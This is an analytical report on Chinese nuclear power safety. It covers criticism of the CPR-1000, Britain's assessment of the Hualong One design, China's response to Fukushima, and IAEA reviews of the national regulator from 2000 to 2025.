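In both embassy cables, diplomats criticized the CPR-1000 as a copy of 1960s Westinghouse technology. In the first, dated 7 August 2008, they warned that China was "vastly increasing the aggregate risk" of its fleet by passing over the AP1000, and repeated Westinghouse's claim that the CPR-1000 was 100 times less safe. The claim made headlines when WikiLeaks released the cables. UPI reported in August 2011 that China had settled for "cheap technology".

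The U.S. Embassy in Beijing did not explain what the factor of 100 measured. It probably refers to the estimated frequency of core damage. Westinghouse's own publications gave about 5 in 10 million per reactor-year for the AP1000 and 5 in 100,000 for the plants then running. If the second figure also holds for the CPR-1000, 22 reactors running for forty years would have an expected number of core-damage accidents of

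22 × 40 × 0.00005 = 0.044

or a chance of a little over 4 per cent of at least one. With the AP1000's figure the chance falls to about 0.04 per cent. The gap would matter a great deal if it were real, but the AP1000's figure rested on calculations for a reactor that had never operated. Poor welding or a badly trained crew could add more risk than the design had removed.

The cables also had a commercial purpose. Their technical information came from a Westinghouse representative who regarded the CPR-1000 as his main competitor in China. In the second cable, of 29 August, the U.S. Embassy in Beijing proposed urging China to adopt more advanced designs to help both Westinghouse and General Electric. It advised concentrating on passive safety systems, an argument that favoured American products, to avoid accidentally supporting the French EPR. These commercial motives don't make the criticism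 false.

Better evidence came from the State Council Research Office, which advises China's cabinet and had no reactor to sell. In January 2011 it recommended limiting nuclear capacity in 2020 to 70 gigawatts in operation and 30 under construction, according to Froggatt and Tuffield, although powerful companies wanted to build more. Some officials had been predicting 80 and 50. The office was worried about quality control in the supply chain, cautioned against starting new Generation II projects, and wanted more Generation III reactors, notably AP1000s. Yet the State Council approved four more CPR-1000s a few days before the Fukushima accident in March, UPI reported.

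Tang Zede of the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation went further. He reportedly said that the CPR-1000 could not meet even China's own 2004 safety standards, and that the new Generation II reactors should not load fuel until their owners had renovated them. Tang's company imported the AP1000, so he had as much of an interest as Westinghouse in criticizing the CPR-1000. The NNSA evidently disagreed with him, since it had licensed the construction of these reactors. Still, he identified the design's weak point, which was severe accidents. The 2004 code covered them at greater length than the rules of the M310's time had.

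The stronger criticism of China's decision to build so many reactors of an older design is that it committed to them just as designs with better protection against core melt became available. A reactor that starts up in 2012 may run until the 2050s or beyond. The design's age is a weak objection by itself, since France was running dozens of reactors of the same family and improving them as it went. Defenders had a good case for the first few units, because the AP1000 was unproven and turned out to be very late, but that case is weaker for the twentieth unit.

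### Hualong One

CGN kept revising its design, first into the CPR1000+, then the ACPR1000, and finally a Generation III reactor called the HPR1000, or Hualong One. China's other large builder, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), has its own version under the same name. The first two units of CGN's version are at Fangchenggang in southern China.

Like Daya Bay, Hualong One has three cooling loops, but its protection against decay heat is very different. The M310 has two sets, or "trains", of emergency cooling pumps. Hualong One has three, each sufficient on its own and housed in a separate building, so that one fire or flood is less likely to disable them all. If every feedwater pump fails, steam from the steam generators can rise to a large tank of water around the top of the containment, condense, and flow back without pumps. If the core melts, operators can flood the outside of the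 reactor vessel to keep the molten fuel inside. The containment has two walls, and CGN designed it to withstand the crash of a large airliner, which the NNSA's committee had not required of the AP1000 in 2009.

CGN wanted to build the UK HPR1000 reactor at Bradwell in Essex, and in January 2017 the British government asked its regulators to assess the design. This assessment is voluntary and comes before any application to build. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handled safety and security, and the Environment Agency handled pollution and waste. The assessment had four steps, according to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022).

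| Step | Dates | What ONR examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January–November 2017 | Preparation only |
| 2 | November 2017–November 2018 | Claims about what the plant can do |
| 3 | November 2018–February 2020 | The reasoning behind the claims |
| 4 | February 2020–January 2022 | The evidence, by detailed sampling |

For the tank around the containment, for example, CGN would claim that the reactor stays cool without feedwater pumps. It would argue that steam rises and condensed water falls fast enough to remove the decay heat. The evidence would be the calculations and tests behind that argument, which ONR's inspectors could ask to see.

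ONR put more than 40 specialist inspectors on the last step and spent about £9.3 million on outside experts over the five years. It sent 1,681 queries and raised 56 "regulatory observations", each a potential shortfall that required new work. It raised no "regulatory issues", the category for faults serious enough to block approval. CGN and its partner EDF made 95 design changes as a result of the assessment.

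A review of how failing equipment might damage the most critical components led the designers to turn about 300 valves to face another way and add restraints to stop pipes from whipping. They replaced fibrous insulation inside the containment with reflective metal, because loose fibres can clog the strainers that emergency cooling water must pass through. They also used different kinds of ventilation equipment so that one fault would be less likely to stop all of it.

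The reactor's digital control platform, FirmSys, caused more concern. In 2008 Liu had said that nobody in China could build such a platform for a nuclear plant. China had since built one, but proving its quality to an outsider was harder. ONR reported that the designers had identified "significant shortfalls" in its production against British expectations for the highest safety class. The designers drew up a programme of corrections that a future operator would have to carry out, and developed a different kind of protection system, based on hardware, as a backup.

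Other changes came from British policy, so they are weak evidence about Chinese safety. Britain expects operators to store spent fuel on site until a deep repository opens. Chinese policy is different, so CGN had to add a store. Fangchenggang's treatment of some solid waste did not suit British practice either.

On 7 February 2022 the regulators accepted the design. ONR's *Regulators complete UK HPR1000 design assessment* (2022) describes it as suitable for construction in Britain, subject to licensing, planning permission and environmental permits. ONR's certificate is valid for ten years but does not permit construction. The assessment left 243 findings for a future operator to resolve. The Environment Agency defines such findings as unresolved matters that are not critical to the decision to start construction.

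### What an outside review can establish

When a company or government declares that a reactor complies with IAEA standards, it usually chooses the evidence and interprets the standard itself. ONR, by contrast, chose what to sample, could withhold its approval, and published its observations along with CGN's plans for addressing them. It also applied a stricter test than compliance. British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a designer who has met every rule must still make further improvements unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. CGN therefore had to explain why it had not reduced the risks further.

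The UK regulator, ONR, produced a strong review of Hualong One because it had five years, commissioned expert support where it lacked people or tools, and had no construction date to meet. The number of questions doesn't explain the review's strength, since China's regulator, the NNSA, sent 2,270 about Sanmen, more than ONR sent about Hualong One.

The result is good evidence that CGN's engineers could defend a modern design in detail before a demanding foreign regulator. It is weaker evidence that China had internalised the standards, because CGN wanted a sale and had help understanding what the British expected from EDF, which had already taken a reactor through the same process. The 95 changes were made to the British version, and CGN and the NNSA decide whether to apply any of them to reactors in China. ONR also did not examine how well Chinese crews weld pipes or report mistakes.

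### The fleet and its exports

Hualong One has replaced the CPR-1000 as the standard reactor for new Chinese plants, but China has not settled on a single design. It developed its own version of the AP1000, the CAP1000, and began adding units of it at Sanmen and Haiyang in 2022. In 2018 it chose two newer Russian VVERs for Xudabao in the north-east, where it had planned six AP1000s. One observer quoted by Nuclear Engineering International took this as a vote of "low confidence" in Westinghouse. China's fleet grew from 11 reactors in 2009 to 51 at the end of 2021, by the IAEA's count, and to 59 by July 2025.

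Exports have gone much more slowly. Nobody has built a Hualong One in Britain. Romania broke off talks with CGN in 2020, and Argentina signed a contract with CNNC in 2022 but has not started construction. In 2026 Pakistan was still the only foreign country running Chinese-built power reactors. It has four smaller units at Chashma and two Hualong Ones at Karachi, which entered service in 2021 and 2022. A third has been under construction at Chashma since the end of 2024. The Karachi reactors are CNNC's version, so the British approval does not cover them.

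The NNSA has played the role in Pakistan that French experts played for it at Daya Bay. Since 1992 it has trained Pakistani inspectors and advised on safety reports and equipment inspections. In 2006 it sent a team to review the Pakistani regulator's technical support body against IAEA standards and Chinese practice. The NNSA's advisers know the reactors well, but they work for the country that is selling them to Pakistan.

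## What did China change after Fukushima?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high then washed over its sea defences. The reactors had already shut down, but the water flooded their backup power supplies and the equipment that carried decay heat to the sea. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions tore open several reactor buildings.

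A year after the Fukushima accident, China had 15 power reactors in operation and 26 under construction, all on the coast. Responding to the accident could mean delaying new projects and paying to modify plants that were already licensed.

### The halt and the inspection

The State Council met on 16 March and ordered an immediate inspection of all nuclear facilities. It also suspended approvals of new plants until it had approved a national nuclear safety plan. Builders could continue existing projects but had to stop at once if a plant did not meet safety standards, according to China's report to an extraordinary meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (People's Republic of China, 2012).

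The State Council approved the safety plans in October 2012, according to *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Post-Fukushima* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2018). The suspension was to last until the plans were approved, so it formally lasted nineteen months, but new projects waited longer. The first to be approved were two more reactors at Hongyanhe, in the north-east, in early 2015.

The halt was less disruptive than its length suggests, because work continued on the 26 reactors already under construction. Inspectors concluded that these plants complied with the rules, so the order to stop work applied to none of them. Still, a halt of a few weeks would probably have satisfied foreign observers, so its nineteen-month length is better evidence of official concern than the announcement was.

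The NNSA ran the inspection with the China Earthquake Administration and the National Energy Administration. The National Energy Administration also plans the growth of nuclear power, so it had an interest in a good result. More than 300 experts took part. Operators first inspected their own plants, the NNSA's technical staff then questioned them, and teams visited the sites. They compared each plant with the rules in force when it was licensed, the current rules, the latest international standards and the early lessons of Fukushima. The work took nine months, from March to December 2011, though the IAEA later said it ended in October.

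The inspectors concluded overall that the plants met the rules under which the NNSA had licensed them, and "basically" met its current rules and the latest IAEA standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016) omits "basically" when it summarises this conclusion, but the word matters because the inspectors had found gaps. Some plants had incomplete guides for managing a severe accident, or none. These guides tell staff what to do once the core has begun to melt. Lam and colleagues, drawing on the published inspection report, add that Daya Bay and Tianwan had no sound plan for an emergency at several reactors at once, which is what Fukushima had faced.

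The worst finding was that the sea could come over the dyke at Qinshan 1. The plant's ground floor stands 5 metres above the reference sea level, and its dyke rose to 9.7 metres. Land reclamation in Hangzhou Bay had since changed how high the water could rise, and the new calculation put the design-basis flood, the highest flood the plant must withstand, at 10.01 metres. *Status and Perspective of China's Nuclear Safety Philosophy and Requirements* (Yang, Li and Chai, 2022), two of whose authors work at the NNSA's technical centre, reports that the plant has since raised the dyke to 12.7 metres. The repair counts in the regulator's favour, but it apparently took the Fukushima accident to prompt the new calculation.

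The inspectors worried less about tsunamis. China's coastal waters are shallow and sheltered by island chains, and the great floods in old Chinese records were mostly typhoon surges. The main danger is a strong earthquake in the Manila Trench, which could send a wave to Guangdong, where Daya Bay stands. Chinese officials judged that risk too small to threaten the plants directly, but admitted that their tsunami research was weak and ordered more of it. Some caution was warranted because Fukushima's designers had also relied on historical tsunamis.

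### Turning failures into numbers

In 2012 the NNSA issued its *General Technical Requirements* for improvements at nuclear plants, so that operators and inspectors would use the same criteria to decide when an improvement was complete. Most of the requirements address specific failures at Fukushima.

| What went wrong at Fukushima | What the NNSA required |
|---|---|
| Seawater flooded generators and switchboards | Protection against the design-basis flood plus the heaviest rainfall expected in 1,000 years |
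| Workers needed some twelve hours to get water into reactor 1 with fire engines | Six hours of heat removal before mobile pumps are connected, and two sets of portable pumping equipment per site |
| Power trucks arrived but could not restore supply in time | Two mobile power supplies, at least one able to drive an emergency cooling pump |
| The wave and its debris disabled equipment across the site | Mobile equipment stored 5 metres above the design-basis flood, over 100 metres from where it is needed, in earthquake-resistant buildings |
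| Nobody knew how much water the spent fuel pools still held | Instruments for the pools' temperature and water level |
| Hydrogen exploded | Better equipment to detect and remove hydrogen |
| Officials abandoned the off-site emergency centre, which lacked suitable air filters | An estimated dose of no more than 100 millisieverts in 30 days inside a plant's emergency control centre |

The six-hour rule covers the most dangerous period. The decay-heat formula given earlier implies that a reactor the size of Daya Bay's gives off enough heat in the first six hours after shutdown to boil away roughly 240 tonnes of water. The plant has to supply that water from its own tanks, for example with a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam. By the sixth hour the heat has fallen to about 0.65 per cent of full power, and a mobile pump needs to supply only about 30 tonnes an hour. Mobile pumps alone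 would not have been enough at Fukushima's reactor 1, where the core was probably melting within six hours of the tsunami.

At Qinshan, the storage rule puts the mobile equipment about 15 metres above the reference level, close to the height of the Fukushima wave. The 100-metre distance makes it less likely that one explosion or collapsing building will destroy both the fixed equipment and its mobile replacement.

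The dose limit for the control centre is harder to judge. Staff could receive a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts in a month, which is five years' worth under the usual international limit for nuclear workers, an average of 20 a year. Japan's limit for emergency workers was also 100 millisieverts, and its government had to raise it to 250 during the accident. Chinese staff who received the full dose indoors would have no allowance left for going outside to connect a pump.

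The flood rule has a more serious weakness. It adds extreme rain to the existing design-basis flood, but Fukushima's design-basis flood was far too low. Adding rain gives some margin against such an error, but not much if the sea is several metres higher than expected.

The requirements also let a plant plan for accidents at only two reactors at once. Fukushima had three meltdowns, and Chinese sites usually have four to six reactors. Reviewers from the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the industry's peer-review body, have questioned Chinese plants about this. Yang and colleagues reply that China's sites are safer and its reactors newer, and that neighbouring plants and regional rescue centres could send more equipment. But they list the number of mobile pumps and generators at large sites as an unsolved problem. A typhoon or earthquake that damaged several reactors might also block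 the roads needed to bring in equipment.

In February 2012 the NNSA ordered a further study of how far each operating plant could go beyond its design limits. It found that the plants could withstand at least 1.5 times their design earthquake and had enough battery power for at least eight hours without other electricity. Daya Bay demolished a disused reservoir left over from its construction, in case it burst. The study also found that a flood that caused a blackout and cut off the heat sink together, as happened at Fukushima, could have "more severe consequences".

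### Who checked the work

China planned to spend 80 billion yuan (about $13 billion) over three years on improving safety at the 41 reactors then running or under construction. That is about $300 million per reactor, a large sum for plants that had just passed an inspection. Actual spending may have differed.

The NNSA set separate deadlines for each plant. Qinshan had to seal doors, vents and cable openings and put up temporary flood barriers in 2011, then finish the permanent flood defences and add a diesel generator by the end of 2013. The NNSA reviewed progress each September from 2011 to 2013, and its regional offices inspected the finished work between 2012 and 2014. At new plants, inspectors checked the changes before the first fuel loading. A nationwide inspection that the NNSA organised in 2015, after a warehouse explosion in Tianjin, covered the improvements again.

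The severe accident guides went to a different reviewer, the China Nuclear Energy Association, whose members include the utilities. Its engineers understand the plants, but they work for the companies that wrote the guides or for those companies' partners.

The IAEA team that came to Beijing in August and September 2016 approved of nearly all this. It called the technical measures "adequate and fairly complete" and their completion within three years "exemplary". It was also impressed that China had included research reactors and fuel factories. Owners of old fuel facilities had either reinforced them against earthquakes or begun to close them, expensive steps that a purely formal inspection would be unlikely to prompt.

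The IAEA team's praise is good evidence that the NNSA had a sensible programme and followed it up, but weaker evidence about the equipment. The team had eleven days to review the whole regulatory system, and one expert, Ivan Lux of Hungary, handled the Fukushima chapter. The team visited only one power plant, Fuqing, which was still under construction when the first repairs fell due. It did not inspect the dyke at Qinshan or watch a crew connect a pump at Daya Bay. It relied on documents, interviews and the NNSA's self-assessment to judge the state of the work across the fleet.

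The NNSA also issued the requirements as a trial version because it expected to learn more about the accident. Some of their content has since moved into regulations with full legal force. The 2016 design code covers portable equipment, and the IAEA text on which the new operation code is based covers severe accident guides. China therefore did reasonably well on the first of the five tests, binding text, though updating the operation code took about a decade.

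### "Genuine or rhetoric?"

Lam and colleagues, mostly engineers at the University of Hong Kong, asked whether China's response to Fukushima was "genuine or rhetoric". For the first of two analyses, they collected 1,082 articles on nuclear power published between March 2008 and March 2013 in three state-run English-language newspapers, *China Daily*, *Shanghai Daily* and *Shenzhen Daily*. They used software to compare articles from before and after the accident by word frequency, the words typical of each period, themes, and the words that appeared near "nuclear power".

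The word "safety" appeared 78 times in the newspapers before the accident and 381 times after it, although the later body of text was slightly smaller. "Accident" rose from 17 to 129. Investment in nuclear power remained a main theme, but building new plants did not. The newspapers also linked nuclear power more closely with climate change, which Lam and colleagues interpreted as a way of justifying further construction.

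Much of this would have happened in any newspaper in the world after such an accident. The words most typical of the later period include "Japan", "tsunami" and "salt", the last presumably because Chinese shoppers had bought up iodised salt in the mistaken belief that it would protect them from radiation. A comparison with newspapers elsewhere could have separated official concern from ordinary news, but the study did not include one. The study also used English-language papers, because the software handled English better. These papers show what the state wanted foreigners to read, which may differ from what it told plant managers.

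The results also depend on which articles are included. *China's Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, a later version of the study by Lam, Cheung and colleagues, kept only articles with "nuclear" in the headline and extended the period to 2017, which left 234. This time construction was the largest theme in the three years after the accident. "Safety" rose from 1.3 to 5.4 mentions per thousand words, then fell to 2.4 after 2014. These counts suggest that official attention to safety rose and that much of it faded within a few years, but the researchers warned that the rise need not reflect any change in actual safety measures.

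The second part of the study, a review of plant performance and governance, is therefore more useful. Lam and colleagues found that reactor design and operation were strong, but that government bodies had overlapping responsibilities and that the supply of experienced staff, safety culture and openness were weak. The government's record on openness was mixed. In June 2012 it published the inspection report, including the weaknesses identified, and a draft safety plan. It received about 600 comments in two weeks, some from Greenpeace and other campaigners, and revised the plan. But it did not publish the full text of the two nuclear power plans that the State Council approved that October.

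They concluded that China's priority on safety was "beyond rhetoric" and moving "progressively towards genuine". That seems fair, although some of their evidence was old. They used the 2012 inspection report to describe the gaps in emergency planning at Daya Bay and Tianwan as current in 2018, but the IAEA had reported in 2016 that every operating plant had completed and exercised its plans.

### New designs and inland sites

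The safety plans of 2012 set stricter targets for new reactors. Until 2015, the calculated frequency of core damage in a new design had to be below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, a tenth of the limit for existing reactors. If the calculations are right, a fleet of a hundred reactors at the new limit would have one core-damage accident in a thousand years on average, compared with one in a century at the old limit. The limit for a large release of radioactive material was one in a million per reactor-year.

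For plants built after 2015, designers were to try to "practically eliminate" large releases. This means including specific features against each way a large release could happen, then showing that any release still possible is extremely unlikely. The NNSA's guideline for reviewing Hualong One uses a figure of one in ten million per year. The plans also required new designs to meet Generation III standards, which in effect ended the argument over ordering more CPR-1000s.

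Fukushima hastened this shift more than it caused it. The State Council's research office had advised against new Generation II projects two months before the accident. According to Yang and colleagues, the designers of two reactors at Yangjiang in Guangdong had also already chosen to add a way of keeping a molten core inside its vessel, though no rule required it. If so, their choice is better evidence of internalisation than anything China did in the months after March 2011, when the disaster had created pressure to act.

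The change was gradual. The Hongyanhe reactors approved in 2015 were ACPR1000s, which preceded the more advanced Hualong One. Lam and colleagues expected improved Generation II designs to keep most of the market for some time because the transfer of AP1000 technology was slow, but Hualong One overtook those designs.

The longest-lasting restriction is the halt on inland construction that China imposed after Fukushima. Before the accident, it had chosen sites for its first inland plants in Hubei, Hunan and Jiangxi, provinces along the middle Yangtze, and planned four reactors in each province. Willis (2024), in *Don't Panic US*, gives two main reasons for the halt. Chinese citizens are more hostile to inland reactors than to coastal ones, and reactors need a lot of cooling water in regions where farms, factories and hydroelectric dams already compete for it. Philip Andrews-Speed, an energy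 specialist at Oxford, told Willis that the government probably considered it too risky to "agitate the public further".

The halt on inland plants has been expensive for the companies and provinces that had prepared sites, and it has lasted longer than foreign interest in China's response to Fukushima. It is weak evidence of how closely China follows IAEA standards, because those standards allow inland plants. France and the United States have run reactors on rivers for decades. China's government seems to have been responding to its own public and to the shortage of water.

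The halt was still in force in May 2024. The reactors the State Council approved in August 2024 and April 2025 were again all on the coast, but it is unclear whether the policy has changed since then.

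## What have IAEA reviews of the Chinese regulator found?

The IAEA reviewed China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, in 2000, 2004, 2010, 2016 and 2025. China had three power reactors in operation at the first review and 59 at the last. The first two reviews were part of the International Regulatory Review Team programme. The other three were part of its successor, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which compares a country's nuclear regulator, and the related laws and ministries, with the IAEA's safety standards. The 2016 team, which praised China's response to Fukushima, went to Beijing mainly to check what the NNSA had done about an earlier team's advice.

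### How a mission works

A government has to ask for an IRRS mission and agree on its scope with the IAEA beforehand. For the 2010 mission, the team's leaders met NNSA officials in Beijing in April to settle what to cover. In May the NNSA sent its documents, a self-assessment based on an IAEA questionnaire, and a plan for correcting the weaknesses it had found. In July seventeen regulators from fifteen countries spent twelve days in China with a few IAEA staff. They interviewed officials and people from the two big nuclear companies, watched NNSA inspectors at work, and visited seven sites, including Qinshan, a fuel factory, a hospital, and a waste repository.

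Each finding is based on a passage in an IAEA standard. A "recommendation" is an improvement the team considers necessary, a "suggestion" is one it considers desirable, and a "good practice" is something other countries could copy. The team drafts its findings during the visit, discusses them with the host and presents them at a closing meeting. The final report follows some months later.

The IAEA's reviews are not audits, because the reviewers cannot demand records, arrive unannounced or order the regulator to change anything, and the host supplies most of what they read.

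The IAEA's reviewers are colleagues of the people they review. Five of the eleven national experts on the 2016 team had been on the 2010 team, which helped them judge progress but also meant they were partly following up their own advice. A Pakistani regulator sat on all three IRRS teams, although Pakistan buys Chinese reactors and the NNSA trains Pakistani inspectors. American and British regulators also sat on all three, so no single country's interests could easily have shaped the findings.

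The 2010 and 2016 reports both open with a warning that the number of findings is "in no way a measure of the status of the regulatory body". The IAEA asks readers not to compare these numbers between countries. They depend on how much a team examined and how candid the host was. For example, the NNSA had identified in its self-assessment many of the gaps that the 2010 team recorded in China's rules for research reactors, so a less candid regulator might have received fewer findings.

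### From the first reviews to 2010

According to the IAEA, the 2004 review team noted China's plan for an atomic energy act and a nuclear safety act, which would consolidate the legal basis of the NNSA's work. Neither act existed by 2010, when another review team found the legal framework comprehensive but somewhat out of date and "fragmented", spread over many documents of different rank. The 2010 team urged the government to pass the two acts within a reasonable time.

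The team made 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions. It wanted a single national policy on nuclear safety, a long-term strategy for radioactive waste, more staff and money for the NNSA, and a clear division of work with the health ministry, which also regulated workers' radiation doses.

The review also found many strengths. Inspectors had free access to the plants and followed up their findings thoroughly, and the NNSA could impose penalties up to the shutdown of a reactor. Every five years, the NNSA also reviewed the oldest research reactors against current rules, although many had been built before those rules existed.

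The team was less satisfied with how the NNSA checked safety analyses. Its technical centre tried to repeat the main accident calculations for each type of reactor. It had suitable computer programs for the older French-derived designs and the Russian ones, but none for gas-cooled, fast or research reactors. The EPR and AP1000 had received their construction permits without these repeat calculations, which the centre planned to do before the operating licences. The reviewers suggested doing such checks before construction, when it is still fairly cheap to change a design.

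Uranium in a fuel factory can start a chain reaction if workers put too much of it together in the wrong shape, so the factory's owner has to show by calculation that this will not happen. The NNSA's technical centre lacked the staff to check these "criticality" calculations and passed them to the China Institute of Atomic Energy. That institute belonged to CNNC, which ran several of the factories, so one part of the company could be checking another's work on the regulator's behalf. The team recommended that any outside analysts be independent of the operators.

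The NNSA also registered many foreign manufacturers of safety equipment but seldom inspected them, relying instead on reports from the Chinese companies buying the equipment. The team asked for more audits of foreign factories, which mattered because China had bought reactors from four other countries.

Some of the plainest findings came from a visit to the Beilong waste repository, about 5 kilometres from Daya Bay. It held waste from Daya Bay and Ling Ao on a temporary permit that did not allow the operator to fill in or cap the vaults. The operator kept no running total of the radioactive substances inside. Visitors put on protective clothing to enter the controlled area, but their bodies were essentially not checked for contamination when they left. The NNSA had announced its inspection in advance, which gave the operator time to prepare.

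### Rules without practice, and practice without rules

The 2010 team found that the NNSA reviewed certain reactor designs using "Evaluation Principles", unpublished documents that were not regulations. The team accepted that such documents were inevitable for a new type of reactor, such as a gas-cooled one, because the existing rules did not fit. But the NNSA also had Evaluation Principles for "Generation II improved" plants, which included the CPR-1000. China's design code did fit those reactors, and the team warned that the principles could relax the code's requirements.

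The Evaluation Principles had already relaxed one requirement, for probabilistic safety assessment. This assessment has three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, level 2 how much radioactive material would escape, and level 3 the harm to people and the environment. According to the IAEA, China's 2004 design code required all three levels, both for failures inside the plant and for outside events such as floods and earthquakes. Under the Evaluation Principles, the NNSA asked only for level 1 and only for failures inside the plant.

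Level 3 is demanding, and few regulators insisted on it, but leaving out floods and earthquakes is harder to defend. Eight months before Fukushima, the NNSA was not asking plants to estimate how often a flood might damage a core, although its own regulation required it to. The 2011 inspection found that the sea could come over the dyke at Qinshan 1.

This is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling. China had adopted the strict requirement in a public regulation but applied an easier one from an unpublished document. The finding lends some support to Tang Zede, the AP1000 importer who reportedly said the CPR-1000 could not meet China's 2004 standards, but it does not prove him right, because the team did not compare the reactor with the code clause by clause. The team told the NNSA to work out how the differences between the two sets of criteria affected safety, which suggests the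 NNSA had not yet done so. The team also said that, in the long run, China should license new plants under its published regulations.

The rules for research reactors and fuel factories had the opposite fault. The team found that the binding regulations for these facilities omitted some IAEA requirements that Chinese operators apparently met in practice. Research reactor designers did not have to provide for storing spent fuel. No rule specific to fuel factories required operators to handle nuclear material so as to prevent an accidental chain reaction, though national standards on the subject existed. Some of the missing requirements appeared only in guides, and others only in the regulations for power plants, which everyone understood to apply.

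If practice really was ahead of the rules, the engineers at these sites had absorbed the standards without being required to. That would be a sign of internalisation without formal adoption, which theories of paper compliance do not predict. However, the evidence came largely from the NNSA's own staff and self-assessment. Also, if an operator's practice had slipped, an inspector would have had trouble finding a rule to cite.

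### What "closed" meant in 2016

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to China* (2016) reviews all 79 findings from 2010. The follow-up team closed 62 and left eight open. It closed another nine "on the basis of progress made and confidence", meaning that the work was unfinished but the team expected China to complete it. Some details in the report show how much leeway the team gave China.

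The 2010 team had recommended a single policy document covering the ten principles in the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals. China offered its nuclear safety plan, which did not spell out all ten. The reviewers found some of the missing principles elsewhere, such as in the State Council's 1986 regulation. They could not find the seventh principle, the protection of future generations, stated anywhere in Chinese law. They decided that the legal framework as a whole reflected that principle's aim, so they closed the recommendation.

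The reviewers also closed a suggestion that China create a single agency for waste disposal, although China had decided against having one. They accepted that making the operator of each repository responsible for its safety met the underlying IAEA requirement. This was reasonable because the standards do not prescribe a particular organisation, but it means that a closed finding does not always show that China took the advice.

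Two of the findings that the reviewers closed on confidence depended on the draft Nuclear Safety Act, which made operators primarily responsible for safety. The reviewers had read a 2013 version. Officials did not give them the latest draft because it was not yet public, but assured them that it kept the main principles. The recommendation to pass the law stayed open in 2016. Officials expected the legislature to finish its readings in 2017, and it passed the law that year.

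The lack of a full waste strategy also remained unresolved. China had plans for the next few years or decades and for particular kinds of waste, including one for spent fuel that ran to 2030. But no document set out how much waste of each kind China had or would have, or what would happen to it in the long term. The reviewers asked, for example, who would monitor a repository after it closed or if its operator ceased to exist. Their leniency on the seventh principle seems odd given this gap, since long-lived waste is the main way a nuclear programme can harm future generations.

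Two of the open findings concerned workers' radiation doses, an area where the 2010 team had seen overlaps between the NNSA and the health authorities. In 2016 the two sides showed the reviewers a joint statement dividing up radiation monitoring in medicine, which suggested progress. But a visit by some of the team to a commercial irradiation plant near Beijing suggested that responsibilities had become more confused. The State Administration of Work Safety had recently taken over some of the health ministry's duties and was not coordinating its supervision of the plant with the NNSA. It had also brought in a disease control centre to evaluate the site every year, and nobody could say how the results would reach the NNSA.

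The IAEA recorded partial progress on research reactors and fuel factories. In 2013 the NNSA had sorted research reactors into three classes, based on their safety features and the possible consequences of a release, so that it could supervise the more dangerous ones more strictly. It was still writing a similar scheme for fuel factories.

The team added three recommendations of its own. The most pressing was that the NNSA should specify what applications to extend a power plant's licence must contain and how it would review them. Qinshan 1 was then five years from the end of its thirty-year design life. The other two concerned money for dismantling smaller facilities and plans for producing less waste.

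The team also encouraged China to invite a full review, because six years had passed since the last one and the nuclear programme had grown fast. China invited one, but the reviewers did not arrive until 2025.

### The 2025 mission

The third IRRS mission, from 30 June to 11 July 2025, was the broadest. Unlike the 2010 mission, it covered transport and the exposure of medical patients. The reviewers watched the regulator's work at seven kinds of site, from a power plant to a hospital. Mark Foy, who led the 24-member team, had previously run ONR, the British regulator that assessed Hualong One. According to the IAEA, he called the NNSA "strong, competent and trusted".

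The team singled out the NNSA's use of artificial intelligence as a good practice. It said the tools made the regulator's decisions, safety oversight and knowledge management significantly more efficient, and described China's advances as "unique". The agency's press release gives no examples of the tools and no figures for the gain in efficiency. Such tools would appeal to a regulator that is short of staff and has a growing fleet to supervise. The team and Chinese officials discussed both the staff shortage and the effect of AI on regulation as policy questions.

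It also praised the NNSA's regular safety meetings with senior people from the whole industry. In 2010 the reviewers had similarly praised the NNSA for bringing manufacturers together to exchange information.

The advice covered four main subjects. The NNSA should have a documented process for drawing up its inspection plans and a comprehensive programme for overseeing safety culture. It should improve how it updates regulations, guides and standards so that they match the latest IAEA editions. China should also clarify how it would protect people in a nuclear or radiological emergency.

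The 2010 team found that the NNSA already wrote an annual inspection plan for each plant and construction site, and that its inspections were systematic. The 2025 team asked for a written method for deciding what goes into such a plan. Without such a method, the choice depends on the judgement of whoever writes the plan. An experienced inspector may choose well, but a regulator that is hiring quickly has many inexperienced inspectors, and two regional offices could examine the same type of reactor quite differently.

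News outlets emphasised different findings. The trade publication World Nuclear News focused on staffing in its headline, *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*, while *China's use of digital, AI tools praised by intl body* (Hou, 2025), in the state-run *China Daily*, led with the praise for AI. A favourable review helps a government that wants to reassure its public and sell reactors, which gives China a reason to invite reviewers whether or not it plans to follow their advice.

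China said it would publish the final report, which the IAEA expected to deliver about three months after the mission. The report did not appear to be public by December 2026. The press release does not give the number of findings, their seriousness, or the status of those left open in 2016.

### Advice that keeps coming back

| Advice | Earliest mission known to have raised it | Later history |
|---|---|---|
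| Pass dedicated nuclear laws | 2004 | Repeated in 2010 and still open in 2016; the Nuclear Safety Law followed in 2017 |
| Write a long-term waste strategy | 2010 | Open in 2016; not in the 2025 press release |
| Coordinate the control of workers' radiation doses | 2010 | Open in 2016; not in the 2025 press release |
| Keep regulations up to date | 2010 | Praise in 2016 for extensive updating; advice repeated in 2025 |
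| Build up oversight of safety culture | 2010 | Advice repeated in 2025 |

The same advice could recur even if the NNSA had acted on it, because the IAEA kept raising its requirements. In 2010 the reviewers measured China against a standard for governments and regulators that the agency's Board had approved only four months earlier. China's fleet was also growing, and a way of sharing inspection findings that worked for 11 reactors might not work for 59.

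The NNSA could not settle the first three items in the table alone. The legislature had to pass the laws, and the atomic energy bill had stalled after its first draft because the organisations involved had to agree on it. A waste strategy depended on the China Atomic Energy Authority and CNNC, and the control of workers' doses depended on the health and work safety authorities. In 1986 China had taken its technical rules straight from the IAEA's codes but had handled the code on governmental organisation separately. Its response to twenty-five years of reviews shows a similar difference. The NNSA acted on most of the advice it could carry out itself, but advice that required ministries to give up or share authority took much longer.

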